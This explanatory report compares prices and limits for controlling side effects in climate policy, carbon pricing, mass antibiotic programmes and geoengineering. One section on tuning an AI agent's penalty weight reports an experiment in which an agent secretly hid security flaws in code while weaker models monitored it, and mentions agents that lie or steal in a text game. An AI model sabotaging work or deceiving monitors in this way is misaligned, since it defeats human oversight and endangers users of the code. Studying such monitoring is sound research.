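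A hard limit needs no such rate. Harm below the limit doesn't count against a plan, and no benefit can justify exceeding the limit, so people have to know where to set it. With a fixed order of priority, the planner compares plans on the most important effect first and considers the next effect only to break a tie. Nobody has to put a value on any effect, but the slightest improvement in the first outweighs any loss in the second.

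### Three ways to cut ten billion tonnes

Suppose a planner has to cut emissions by 10 billion tonnes (10 Gt) and has three options, each of which can cut up to 6 Gt. For each tonne cut, Option A, perhaps energy crops on cleared land, costs $20 and does $60 of harm. Option B costs $50 and does $10 of harm. Option C costs $90 and does no harm.

| Rule | Plan (Gt) | Cost | Harm | Total | Total if A really does $150 of harm a tonne |
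|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm unpriced, or priced at half | 6A + 4B | $320bn | $400bn | $720bn | $1,260bn |
| Harm priced correctly | 4A + 6B | $380bn | $300bn | $680bn | $1,040bn |
| Estimated harm capped at $150bn | 1.5A + 6B + 2.5C | $555bn | $150bn | $705bn | $840bn |
| Least harm first, then least cost | 4B + 6C | $740bn | $40bn | $780bn | $780bn |

With the correct price, A costs $80 a tonne in total and B costs $60, so the planner uses as much B as it can and saves $40bn overall. If the harm is priced at half its true value, A appears to cost $50 and B $55, so the planner makes the same choice as if the harm had no price. The plan changes only when the price reaches 60 percent of the true harm.

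Overpricing the harm by more than about 17 percent also leads to a worse plan. A then looks more expensive than C, so the planner switches to 6B + 4C, and the total rises back to $720bn, the same as with no price.

Under the cap, B and C together do $60bn of harm, which allows another $90bn from A, or 1.5 Gt. This plan costs $25bn more than the best one. Ranking harm first is the most expensive rule if the estimates are right, because the planner buys C at $90 a tonne to avoid $10 of harm from B.

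The order changes if A's true harm is $150 a tonne and nobody knows it. The priced plan then costs $1,040bn and the capped plan $840bn. True harm under the capped plan is $285bn, not $150bn, because the cap applied to estimated harm. Ranking costs even less because it depends only on which option is worse per tonne, and that hasn't changed. But if A's true harm is only $20 a tonne, the priced plan costs $520bn, the capped plan $645bn and the ranked plan $780bn. The cap therefore limits losses when A's harm is badly underestimated but adds cost when it isn't, and the added cost depends on how wrong the estimates are.

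### When a limit beats a price

The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two instruments in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator has to fix either a price or an amount before learning what it will cost firms to comply. Under a price, firms adjust to their real costs, so the amount of harm drifts. Under a limit, the harm stays put and the cost drifts. If marginal cost and marginal harm both follow straight lines, the expected advantage of a price over a limit is:

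σ² · (c − h) / (2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the surprise in marginal cost, c is how fast the cost of avoiding one more unit of harm rises, and h is how fast each further unit of harm gets worse. A price is better when c is larger than h. A limit is better when harm gets worse quickly, as it does near the point where a shrinking rainforest no longer makes enough of its own rain.

In the three-option example, every tonne from A does the same harm, so h is zero and Weitzman's rule favours a price. The cap did better at $150 of harm only because it happened to be stricter. Surprises about harm don't appear in the formula, because they affect both instruments equally as long as they are unrelated to surprises about cost. A planner that priced A's harm at, say, 130 percent of the estimate would have chosen 6B + 4C, which costs $720bn if A does $150 of harm, less than the plan chosen under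 the cap. Designers who fear they have underestimated a harm can therefore raise its price. The practical advantage of a limit is that people can state it in units they can check, such as hectares, without agreeing on what a hectare is worth.

Both instruments can also target the wrong thing. Calvin and colleagues tested a tax on biomass fuel and a ban on clearing protected forest in the same model, with the same rising carbon price on energy and industry. Without a land policy, CO2 reached about 570 parts per million in 2095. Taxing all land carbon, the idealised policy of Wise and colleagues, kept it to 480.

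A low biomass tax hardly slowed deforestation. A high one effectively banned biomass, which saved the forests but raised emissions from energy. Intermediate taxes gave the best results, but at every tax level tested, CO2 ended at least 50 parts per million above the 480 parts per million reached under the idealised policy. The tax was the same wherever the biomass grew, although the damage depends on what grew there before.

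Protecting 95 percent of forests brought the concentration within 19 parts per million of its level under the idealised policy, even though planting shifted to pasture, grassland and shrubland. Protecting half the forest had about half that effect, and protecting a tenth lowered the concentration by only 8 parts per million. Strictly limiting the right quantity therefore worked better than any price on a poor proxy.

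### What a tonne of CO2 costs

Economists have spent more than thirty years pricing the damage from CO2. The social cost of carbon is the present value of everything people lose when one more tonne is emitted. A planner would need similar prices for lost forest, shifted rainfall and more expensive food, and those prices would probably be at least as uncertain as the social cost of carbon.

Much of this work has used Nordhaus's DICE model. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe its latest version. Warming of T degrees reduces world output by the share:

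Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

Barrage and Nordhaus set the constants ψ₁ and ψ₂ in their damage formula so that 3°C of warming costs 3.1 percent of output. Of that, 1.6 points come from a survey of published studies, 1 point from a study of tipping points, and half a point from their own judgement about effects that the studies miss. The studies mostly leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. The formula also doesn't account for how fast the warming happens. It gives a loss of 7.0 percent at 4.5°C, but they say it isn't suited to warming above 4°C.

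Most of the damage comes decades or centuries after the emission, so the discount rate matters even more. Economists often build the rate from three numbers:

r = ρ + ηg

As before, ρ discounts the welfare of later people. Consumption per person grows at the rate g, and η sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If a later generation consumes twice as much, a dollar is worth half as much to it when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2.

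Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, contrasts two well-known choices of ρ and η. The economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds that ρ should be about zero, and set η to 1. Nordhaus tried to match market data, and set ρ to 1.5 percent and η to 2. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, Stern's discount rate is 2 percent and Nordhaus's is 5.5 percent. A loss of $1,000 a century from now then counts as $138 today for Stern and about $5 for Nordhaus. Largely for this reason, Stern's work implied a social cost above $200 a tonne and Nordhaus's implied about $20 or less.

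The current DICE starts with a rate of 4.5 percent that declines over time, and gives $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 under present policies. Barrage and Nordhaus also ran it with constant rates:

| Discount rate | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 5% | $32 |
| 4% | $49 |
| 3% | $87 |
| 2% | $176 |
| 1% | $485 |

Pindyck argues that economics can't choose among these rates. Investors behave as if ρ were between 2 and 5 percent, but how they treat their own money doesn't show what they owe to people who aren't born yet. Pindyck thinks policy makers should choose ρ, so an AI planner that picked its own discount rate would be making that decision for them.

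DICE can also be used to compare a price with a limit. In the model, the policy that best balances costs against damages allows warming to reach 2.6°C in 2100 and makes the world $120 trillion richer, in present value, than current policies do. Adding a 2°C limit reduces the gain to $107 trillion. The $13 trillion difference is less than 0.2 percent of total wealth, so even by the model's own figures, the limit is an inexpensive safeguard in case the damage estimate is too low.

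Every binding limit implies a price. With a 2°C limit, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $75 a tonne, compared with $50 in the optimal scenario. With a 1.5°C limit, it is $3,557, because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. Barrage and Nordhaus treat that limit as infeasible. Anyone who gives a planner a hard limit could check it by computing the implied price, since an absurd price suggests that the limit is too tight.

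### Critics and defenders of the models

Pindyck called the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". Besides criticizing their discounting, Pindyck found no theory or data behind their damage formulas and thought the models provided no information about catastrophe, which may matter most. Averaging the studies that the UN's climate panel surveyed in 2007 gave about a 5 percent chance that doubling CO2 would eventually warm the world by more than 7°C, but Pindyck thought even this implied more knowledge than anyone had. Pindyck later added that attaching probability distributions to such poorly known quantities would not help.

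In 2009, Weitzman showed that if the probability of ever greater warming falls slowly enough, the expected loss has no upper bound and standard cost-benefit analysis can't give an answer. Nordhaus replied that this requires special assumptions, including that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In 2012, Weitzman pointed out that the DICE formula of the time implied a loss of only about a quarter of output at 12°C of warming, which would make much of the planet too hot for people to survive outdoors. He suggested a steeper curve, with losses of half of output at 6°C and 99 percent at 12°C. Both curves are guesses at those temperatures, but the steeper one gives a planner much more reason for caution.

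Barrage and Nordhaus answer that a small model can make the trade-off between present and future clear, and that models aren't supposed to be replicas. They add that different models agree fairly well once they use the same discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* supports this with a separate model. At a discount rate of 2 percent, that model gives $185 a tonne (with a 5 to 95 percent range of $44 to $413), close to DICE's $176.

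The agreement between models answers the charge that DICE's results are peculiar to DICE, but not Pindyck's charge about damage, because models can agree by leaving out the same things. With a damage estimate about three times as large, which Barrage and Nordhaus took from another review, DICE itself gives $124. The half point they added by judgement is the sort of number Pindyck dislikes, but omitting it would have priced the missing effects at zero, which is probably a worse guess.

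### New estimates and a retraction

Several recent studies estimate much higher damages. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated a social cost of $1,056 a tonne (Harvard University, 2024). They measured how economies respond to changes in global temperature, whereas the $185 estimate relied on local temperature changes. Marshall Burke's group estimated the worldwide damage from American emissions since 1990 at more than $10 trillion (Stanford University, *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions*, 2026). They found that a very hot year can hold back an economy for a long time afterwards. Counting those delayed effects made the damage attributed to one large oil company nearly five times as large.

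Burke's group also calculated that if a tonne of CO2 stays in the air for 25 years before someone removes it, half of its expected damage has already happened. A planner that overshoots a climate limit and cleans up later can't undo that half.

Other researchers have added one missing effect at a time. Bernie Bastien-Olvera led a study of mangroves and other marine ecosystems, covered in Eos' *With the ocean included the social cost of carbon doubles*. Ocean damage added $46.20 a tonne to the social cost of carbon, bringing it to $97.20, according to Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026). Nordqvist's *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (2026) reported that lost work in the heat adds $41 for a tonne emitted in 2025. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November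 2026) found that models spreading warming evenly over the seasons understate mid-century damage by about 16 percent.

A planner can't simply add these figures up, because the studies start from different totals and may count some losses twice. The sum would also have to include gains. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet on the costs of climate change, lists lower heating bills, fewer deaths from cold and better harvests of some crops. It also notes that local gains and losses can cancel out in a global total when activity just moves elsewhere. If side effects were priced from that total, a planner could ruin one port without penalty as long as another port took over its trade.

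In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published the most prominent estimate of recent years, a study in *Nature* that predicted climate damage of $38 trillion a year by 2049. They have since withdrawn it, for reasons Retraction Watch (2025) describes. Critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. The method had projected a 62 percent loss of world output by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier estimates, but removing Uzbekistan brought the result close to them. Christof Schötz separately showed that the study understated its uncertainty because it treated regions with linked economies as independent evidence.

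When the researchers corrected the data and the method, their estimate of lost income after 26 years fell only from 19 to 17 percent, with a wider range. Schötz said the correction still ignored many of the links. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper in December 2025. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research accepted responsibility for the error and said a new version would be submitted.

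By then, a network of central banks had built the original result into its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. An automated planner could adopt a faulty price in the same way and act on it in every market at once. Its operators would need to record which estimates each decision depended on, so they could rerun the affected decisions after a correction.

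### Hunger under a uniform carbon tax

Even a perfect carbon price does not account for whether people have enough to eat. In *Risk of increased food insecurity under stringent global climate change mitigation policy*, Hasegawa, Fujimori and colleagues (2018) ran eight models of world agriculture to 2050, all with the same carbon tax everywhere. The tax raises food prices because farmers pay for their own emissions, clearing new land costs more, and demand for biofuel pushes up land rents.

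The researchers compared a world that follows a 2°C path by means of the tax with one that has no climate policy and is on course for 2.7°C in 2100. The figures are changes from a 2050 without any further climate change, under middling assumptions about population and income, with the range across models in brackets:

| World in 2050 | More people at risk of hunger | Fewer calories per person per day |
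|---|---|---|
| No climate policy | 24 million (2 to 56) | 45 (2 to 68) |
| 2°C path with a uniform tax | 78 million (0 to 170) | 110 (8 to 170) |

Most of the increase in the number of people at risk of hunger on the 2°C path comes from the tax, not the remaining climate change. About 12 million of the additional people at risk live in Sub-Saharan Africa and 16 million in South Asia. The hunger figures leave out one of the eight models, in which people eat the same amount whatever food costs. The tax per tonne of carbon is the same everywhere, but families that already spend most of their income on food have little else to cut when food prices rise.

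Ending the analysis in 2050 makes the policy look worse than it would over a longer period, because by then people have paid the tax for decades, while much of the warming it prevents would have come later. Hasegawa and colleagues say their results aren't an argument against cutting emissions. They suggest spending some of the tax revenue on food aid and helping farmers in poor countries adopt more efficient methods. Developing countries produce about half of the world's milk and beef but three quarters of the greenhouse gases from cattle and other ruminants.

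Shinichiro Fujimori and colleagues followed this up in 2019 with further model comparisons. In European Scientist's *Balancing food security and climate change mitigation policies*, Keywan Riahi comments that shielding the poor would cost relatively little if governments managed it properly. That suggests giving a planner both the uniform carbon price and a limit on hunger in each region, with food aid as one permitted way to stay within the limit. A single price would have to express hunger in dollars, and valuing food by what buyers can pay gives the least weight to the hungriest people.

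### Limits in science and law

The best-known global limits are the planetary boundaries that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. They chose nine processes, such as climate change, forest loss and the flow of nitrogen from fertiliser, and placed each boundary at the cautious end of the range in which they thought serious change might begin. The boundary for CO2 is 350 parts per million.

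The atmosphere passed that level in the 1980s, and in 2025 the Potsdam Institute counted seven of the nine boundaries as crossed. A planner that had to stay within all nine would therefore start with no permitted plan. Its designers could instead forbid it to push any process further over its boundary. But that rule would prevent it from planting energy crops to bring CO2 back down, because the crops would use land, water and fertiliser and so worsen several other processes.

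When constraints conflict, designers have to rank them, or the software will determine which one is broken. Suppose the three-option planner has a target of 10 Gt but may do no more than $30bn of harm. The most it can cut within that limit is 6C + 3B, or 9 Gt. If the limit ranks first, the planner misses its target by 1 Gt. If the target ranks first, it cuts the full 10 Gt and does $40bn of harm.

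The European Union's 2020 rules on sustainable investment set legal limits on side effects. They list six environmental objectives: limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting water, moving to a circular economy, reducing pollution and protecting biodiversity. An activity counts as sustainable only if it contributes substantially to one of them and does "no significant harm" to the other five. Technical criteria define significant harm. For instance, some power stations that count as helping with adaptation must emit less than 270 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour.

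Under this test, a dam that ruins a river fails however much carbon it saves, whereas a price would let the carbon savings make up for the damage. But food prices aren't among the six objectives, so the test would mostly miss the hunger that Hasegawa and colleagues describe. The test also applies to each activity separately, so ten thousand projects that each do slightly less than significant harm could all pass. An optimizer would look for such projects because it isn't penalized for harm below a limit. The capped planner in the example likewise used up all of its $150bn.

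### Choosing λ for an AI agent

For an AI agent with an impact penalty, the designer settles all these questions by choosing one number, λ, the weight on the penalty. If λ is too large, it can stop the agent from working at all, as happened in SafeLife. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ also has to convert units, since the reward may be measured in tonnes of CO2 and the deviation in lost reachability. Turner's group suggested reading λ as the designer's belief about how badly the stated reward might be wrong.

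It can also stand in for a limit. In the three-option example, λ multiplies the estimated harm. Replacing a tonne of A with a tonne of C costs $70 more and avoids $60 of harm, so the λ that corresponds to the $150bn cap is 70/60, or about 1.17. But at that value A and C look equally good to the agent, and it might take 4 Gt from A or none. A slightly lower λ leads to $300bn of harm and a slightly higher one to $60bn, so no value of λ reliably produces the capped plan.

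Designers usually start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can skip the good values. The best plan in the example needs a λ between 0.6 and 1.17. A designer who starts at 2 and goes down in steps of 0.75 tries 2, 1.25 and 0.5, and sees the agent go from too cautious to careless without finding that plan. The designer could go back and take smaller steps if this happened in a simulator, but on the real planet the careless trial would already have done its damage.

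Overman and Bayati propose to adjust λ while the agent runs. People choose a tolerable rate of harm, α, and after each action the program applies a simple rule:

new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and η is here the step size, not the economists' η. With α at 5 percent and η at 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action cancels out nineteen harmless ones, so the rate of harm settles near one in twenty. In effect, people set the limit α, and the program adjusts the price λ until the rate of harm meets it.

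An experiment tested this on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing only four random files from the project. A solution's penalty was the difference between its scores and those of the simplest solution, which was always safe.

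| Rule | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the simplest solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The program kept close to its limit but became much less useful. At 5 percent, the agent gained only 2.3 of the 17 points available between the safest rule and no penalty. The trade-off was milder in a text adventure game where the agent could lie, steal or betray people to get ahead. With α at 15 percent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent and the agent earned about the same reward.

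Overman and Bayati also prove a bound. After n actions, the rate of harm is at most:

α + (1 + (λ_max − λ_start)/η) / n

At λ_max and above, the agent always chooses the safe option. Suppose λ_max is 3, λ starts at 0, and α and η are as before. After 300 actions, the bound is 8.7 percent. A climate planner that makes one decision every five years would make about 15 decisions by the end of the century, and its bound would be 78 percent, which is too high to offer useful protection. If each result took 30 years to appear, the bound would rise by 40 percentage points.

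Raising the step size η to 3 lowers the bound to 18 percent, but a single failure then raises λ by 2.85, and it takes nineteen safe decisions, or 95 years, to bring it back down. The proof also requires an option that never does harm, and a solar geoengineering programme has no such option once stopping would cause rapid warming. Because the method controls an average rate, Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, for which they recommend monitoring each action separately.

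## Weighing fewer child deaths against antibiotic resistance

Several research teams have given the antibiotic azithromycin to whole communities of young children in Africa, sick or well, to see whether it would reduce deaths. It did in the two largest trials. The drug also favours bacteria that can survive it, so it may no longer work for later patients. The World Health Organization (WHO) and several African governments have had to weigh these effects against each other, and anyone who gave an AI planner the target of reducing disease would have to do the same.

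### Deaths and illness in one unit

Health planners often measure disease burden in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × severity weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If a child dies at age one, when a reference table gives her 80 more years, her death adds 80 DALYs. A week of diarrhoea with a weight of 0.2 adds 0.2 × 7/365, or about 0.004. A planner told to minimise DALYs would therefore prevent that one death rather than 20,000 such weeks of diarrhoea.

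A healthy child who carries resistant bacteria adds nothing to the DALY total. If the bacteria cause a fatal, untreatable pneumonia ten years later, the death will count in that year's DALYs, but nobody will subtract it from the programme's benefits unless someone has forecast it. WHO (2020) cites estimates that mass azithromycin costs between $9.98 and $14.26 per DALY averted, which is very cheap. It also found too little data to determine how resistant strains would affect public health, so there was no reliable estimate of the harm to future patients.

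### Treating every child, or only infants

The first of the two large trials was MORDOR, whose French name means "oral macrolides to reduce deaths with an eye on resistance". Macrolides are the family of antibiotics that includes azithromycin. Keenan, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa*, randomly assigned 1,533 communities to azithromycin or a placebo. Field workers went from house to house every six months, offered a dose to each child aged 1 to 59 months, and recorded at the next visit who had died. After four rounds, the results were:

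| Country | Deaths per 1,000 children a year, placebo | Reduction with azithromycin (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 27.5 | 18.1% (10.0 to 25.5) |
| Malawi | 9.6 | 5.7% (−9.7 to 18.9) |
| Tanzania | 5.5 | 3.4% (−21.2 to 23.0) |
| All three | 16.5 | 13.5% (6.7 to 19.8) |

The reduction was largest, at 24.9 percent, in babies aged 1 to 5 months, but the differences between age groups and between countries were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The trial did not investigate how the drug prevents deaths. Malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia together caused about 70 percent of the deaths in a sample, and azithromycin has some effect against all three.

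The second trial, AVENIR, tested which children should get the drug. O'Brien, Arzika and colleagues (*Azithromycin to Reduce Mortality*, 2024) divided 3,000 communities in Niger into three groups. One group gave azithromycin to all children aged 1 to 59 months, another gave it only to infants aged 1 to 11 months, and the third gave a placebo. Treating every child lowered deaths from 13.9 to 11.9 per 1,000 children a year, a cut of 14 percent, according to *Trial supports mass azithromycin distribution to all kids under 5*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota.

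Infants also did better when older children received the drug. Their death rate was 23.9 per 1,000 with placebo, 22.3 when only infants received azithromycin and 18.5 when all children under five did. The difference between 23.9 and 22.3 could be due to chance. O'Brien told CIDRAP that large reductions in infant deaths seem to require an effect on the whole community, presumably because treated older children pass on fewer infections.

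Two more trials that treated only infants found no benefit. CIDRAP reported that infants in Mali who received azithromycin twice a year died at the same rate as those who received a placebo. In Burkina Faso, *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children* found 2.6 deaths per 1,000 a year with the drug and 2.5 without. Deaths there were so rare that the trial could have missed a reduction of up to 25 percent.

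### Resistance in the treated villages

In a smaller trial linked to MORDOR, researchers took swabs from children's noses, throats and guts in thirty villages in Niger. *Temporal Trends in Phenotypic Macrolide and Nonmacrolide Resistance for Streptococcus pneumoniae* found that after two years, macrolide resistance in pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, was four times as high in the treated villages as in the placebo villages. *Selection of Macrolide and Non-Macrolide Resistance with Mass Azithromycin Distribution* found that after four years of treatment, genetic markers of macrolide resistance in the gut were 7.5 times as common as in the placebo villages.

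Markers of resistance to other antibiotics had also increased, including to beta-lactams, the family that contains penicillin. *Gut Resistome of Preschool Children After Prolonged Mass Azithromycin Distribution* reports that this wider resistance became apparent only after three years of treatment, so a two-year trial would have missed it.

AVENIR's resistance results cover two years. Doan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx*, sampled 50 villages from each group. Macrolide resistance genes in the gut were 1.16 times as abundant in villages where every child under five had received azithromycin as in the placebo villages. They were 1.04 times as abundant where only infants had received it, a difference that could be due to chance. Resistance to other drug families had not detectably increased. In the nose and throat,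 the estimate for treating every child was 2.14 times the placebo level, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 4.99, so the trial can't rule out a large increase.

The fall from 7.5 to 1.16 is weak evidence that the treatment became safer. Doan and colleagues think that resistance was already more common in the area by then, and that resistant bacteria may have spread from treated villages to placebo villages. Either would bring the ratio closer to 1 without making the treatment any safer. For example, a ratio of 7 adds 12 units of resistance to a background of 2, while a ratio of 1.16 adds 16 units to a background of 100. The researchers also measured resistance genes rather than whether the drug still killed the bacteria, and they did not sample treated children who had since turned five.

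The trial of infants in Mali did test live bacteria. *Analysis of antimicrobial resistance in the LAKANA trial of azithromycin administration* (Juma et al., 2026) found macrolide resistance in 14.5 percent of pneumococcus with twice-yearly treatment and 13.4 percent with placebo, three years after the villages joined. With treatment every three months, resistance was 17.2 percent in pneumococcus. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, it was 9.1 percent with treatment every three months and 5.1 percent with placebo. The increases under the more frequent treatment may be due to chance, but Juma and colleagues could not rule out a real increase.

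None of these studies counted people who fell ill or died because an antibiotic failed. In a follow-up trial, AVENIR II, researchers are taking samples from sick children at health posts to learn whether resistant bacteria are causing disease.

### What WHO advised and what governments did

In 2020, before AVENIR's results came out, WHO's expert panel advised strongly against universal use of mass azithromycin in low- and middle-income countries. It also advised considering the drug for infants aged 1 to 11 months in parts of sub-Saharan Africa where more than 60 of every 1,000 babies die before their first birthday, or more than 80 before their fifth. The panel rated the evidence for both recommendations as low quality.

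Countries that treat infants under this advice should continuously monitor deaths, adverse effects and resistance, and strengthen other measures such as seasonal malaria drugs. They should test bacteria from the nose and throat, the gut and serious infections for resistance to every antibiotic on WHO's essential medicines list for that country. Parents should be able to refuse the treatment.

The panel chose infants because they die at the highest rate and had benefited most in MORDOR, and because treating a narrow age range takes fewer doses. It found the conflict between today's patients and future ones hard to resolve. It favoured today's patients because the deaths they faced were real, whereas deaths from resistance were still hypothetical. The panel also judged that the families concerned would care more about child deaths than about resistance, but it based this on its members' own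 experience.

It is reasonable to act on a known benefit while monitoring for an uncertain harm if the results can lead to stopping the programme. The recommendation gives the death rates at which treatment may start, but no level of resistance at which it should end.

WHO expected its 2020 advice to last two or three years. On 29 April 2026, WHO (2026) announced that it was preparing new guidelines and that an expert group would meet in Geneva from 30 June to 2 July. It does not appear to have published new recommendations by early December, so the 2020 advice remains in place. Governments have gone further than that advice. Doan and colleagues report that Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali now run large programmes for all children aged 1 to 59 months. According to *15.7m children reached across Northern States under SARMAAN* (Babalola, 2026), Nigeria's programme had reached 15.76 million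 children by September.

The case for treating all young children rests mainly on AVENIR, but supporters also have reasons to think resistance may stay manageable. Tom Lietman, who worked on both large trials, told CIDRAP that resistance could level off because children leave the programme at five and untreated babies join it. Doan and colleagues cite a study in which gut resistance was about the same after five years of treatment as after two or three, although the study had no placebo group for the full period. In MORDOR, the drug's estimated effect on deaths grew from 7 percent in the first six months to 22 percent in the last. Growing resistance would tend to shrink that effect. Many families in rural Niger also can't get an antibiotic when a child falls ill.

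The case for limiting antibiotics is strongest where fewer children die. By MORDOR's estimates, treating 1,000 children for a year prevented about 5 deaths in Niger but only 0.2 in Tanzania. Preventing a death therefore took more than 25 times as many doses in Tanzania, and every dose favours resistant bacteria. Doan and colleagues also warn that repeated antibiotics in early childhood may harm gut health in ways that take decades to appear. Even in Niger, Lietman says the programme "wouldn't be forever" and sees it as a stopgap until health care improves.

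For places like rural Niger, the trials support treating all young children rather than only infants, because treating only infants seems to lose most of the benefit. The trials can't show how many years of treatment would be too many.

### If a planner counted only this year's deaths

People, not an AI system, drew up these programmes and made all of the decisions. The analogy below combines AVENIR's death rates with invented figures for the harm from resistance.

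Suppose a district has 100,000 children aged 1 to 59 months and a fifth of them are infants, as in MORDOR. Treating them all takes 200,000 doses a year and prevents 200 deaths. Treating only the infants takes 40,000 doses and prevents about 32.

An optimizer scored on deaths averted this year would treat every child, even in districts where the drug prevents hardly any deaths, unless its budget ran out. It would spend nothing on testing for resistance, because no test result could change its score.

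People could instead put a price on resistance by charging the planner for the future deaths they expect each dose to cause. The planner's score is then the deaths it prevents this year minus that charge:

| Future deaths charged per 1,000 doses | Score for treating all children | Score for treating infants only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 20 | −4 |
| 1.2 | −40 | −16 |

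The planner treats everyone while the penalty is below 1 and nobody once it is above 1. It does not choose to treat only infants at any penalty, because that programme prevents fewer deaths per dose. Penalising the measured increase in gut resistance, 16 percent against 4 percent, has the same result. But the estimate for infants is uncertain. *Azithromycin to Reduce Mortality* gives a range that extends to a 19 percent reduction in deaths, or about 91 deaths prevented. Treating only infants would then be best at any penalty from about 0.7 to 2.3. Nobody yet knows whether the right penalty is 0.1 or 2.

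People could also limit eligibility. If the planner may treat only infants, it uses at most 40,000 doses in two rounds a year. But if the limit covers only age, the planner could switch to four rounds. In Mali, infants treated every three months had an estimated 7 percent fewer deaths than those on placebo. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a planner that ranks plans by their best estimate would choose four rounds and double the number of doses. WHO's advice also covers frequency, suggesting one dose every six months.

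A longer scoring period includes more future patients in the total, but the end date can distort the plan, as it did for temperature targets set for 2100. Suppose each year of treating all the children prevents 200 deaths but leaves behind enough resistance to cause 30 deaths in every later year. Over a 20-year scoring period, treatment in year 1 causes 570 deaths, while treatment in year 14 causes only 180 before the scoring stops. The planner would therefore withhold the drug for 13 years, then treat all the children for the last seven, because deaths from resistance after year 20 are not counted.

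If resistance levelled off at 60 extra deaths a year, as Lietman's theory would allow, the same planner would treat everyone from the start. The right policy therefore depends on how resistance grows and how many people it kills, and researchers can learn this only by continuing to measure both.

AVENIR II has no fixed end date of this kind. Its registry entry describes a review every two years as Niger's programme expands. To help decide when to stop, researchers will compare child deaths with the United Nations target of at most 25 per 1,000 live births.

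## Designing a cooling programme around more than temperature

A programme that cooled the planet would also change rainfall, ozone and the seasons, even if it kept the global temperature exactly on target. It would be harder to end than a mass drug programme. When a government ends a mass drug programme, the deaths it was preventing return at roughly their old rate, but ending a cooling programme could cause decades of suppressed warming to occur within years.

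The best-known method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where the gas turns into droplets of sulphuric acid. Winds spread the droplets into a thin haze that reflects some sunlight back into space, as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, and people disagree about whether to research it. Most of what scientists know about its side effects comes from volcanoes and climate models.

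### What a temperature target leaves out

The haze doesn't reduce CO2, which keeps dissolving in the sea. Cavraro (2024), in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, notes that reflecting sunlight therefore doesn't relieve ocean acidification. The droplets also damage the ozone layer because reactions on their surfaces turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone, as Brody and colleagues explain. This harm should shrink over the century because the Montreal Protocol phased out the main sources of that chlorine. The sulphur eventually comes down, some of it as acid rain.

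The atmosphere loses heat by radiating it and regains much of it when water vapour condenses into rain. Extra CO2 slows the heat loss, which reduces rainfall, but it also warms the surface, which increases rainfall by a larger amount. If haze cancels the surface warming, CO2's direct effect remains and rainfall drops below its original level.

Suppose greenhouse gases have warmed a planet by 2°C and increased its rainfall by 3 percent, and each unit of haze cools it by 1°C and reduces its rainfall by 2 percent. No amount of haze can restore both temperature and rainfall. Two units restore the temperature but leave rainfall 1 percent too low, while one and a half units restore the rainfall but leave the planet 0.5°C too warm.

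The haze also reduces rain independently of surface cooling. McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere*, isolated this effect by holding sea-surface temperatures fixed and adding a thick haze, at the high end of what most scenarios assume. The droplets absorbed heat rising from below, and the warmed stratosphere radiated some of it back down. This heated the air in which storm clouds form and weakened the rising currents that feed them. Average tropical rainfall fell by 2.1 percent in both a global model and a finer model of an idealised ocean. A controller that monitors only surface temperature would not detect this loss.

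### Holding three temperatures at once

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives*, tried to avoid some of these side effects by giving a controller three targets. Each is a global average of the temperature T, with weights that depend on the latitude ψ:

T₀ = average of T

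T₁ = average of T · sin ψ

T₂ = average of T · (3 sin² ψ − 1)/2

T₀ is the global average temperature. T₁ rises when the north warms more than the south, and T₂ rises when the poles warm more than the equator. Earlier simulations had shown that haze made in the tropics tends to leave the poles too warm and to cool the north more than the south, which can shift the tropical rains.

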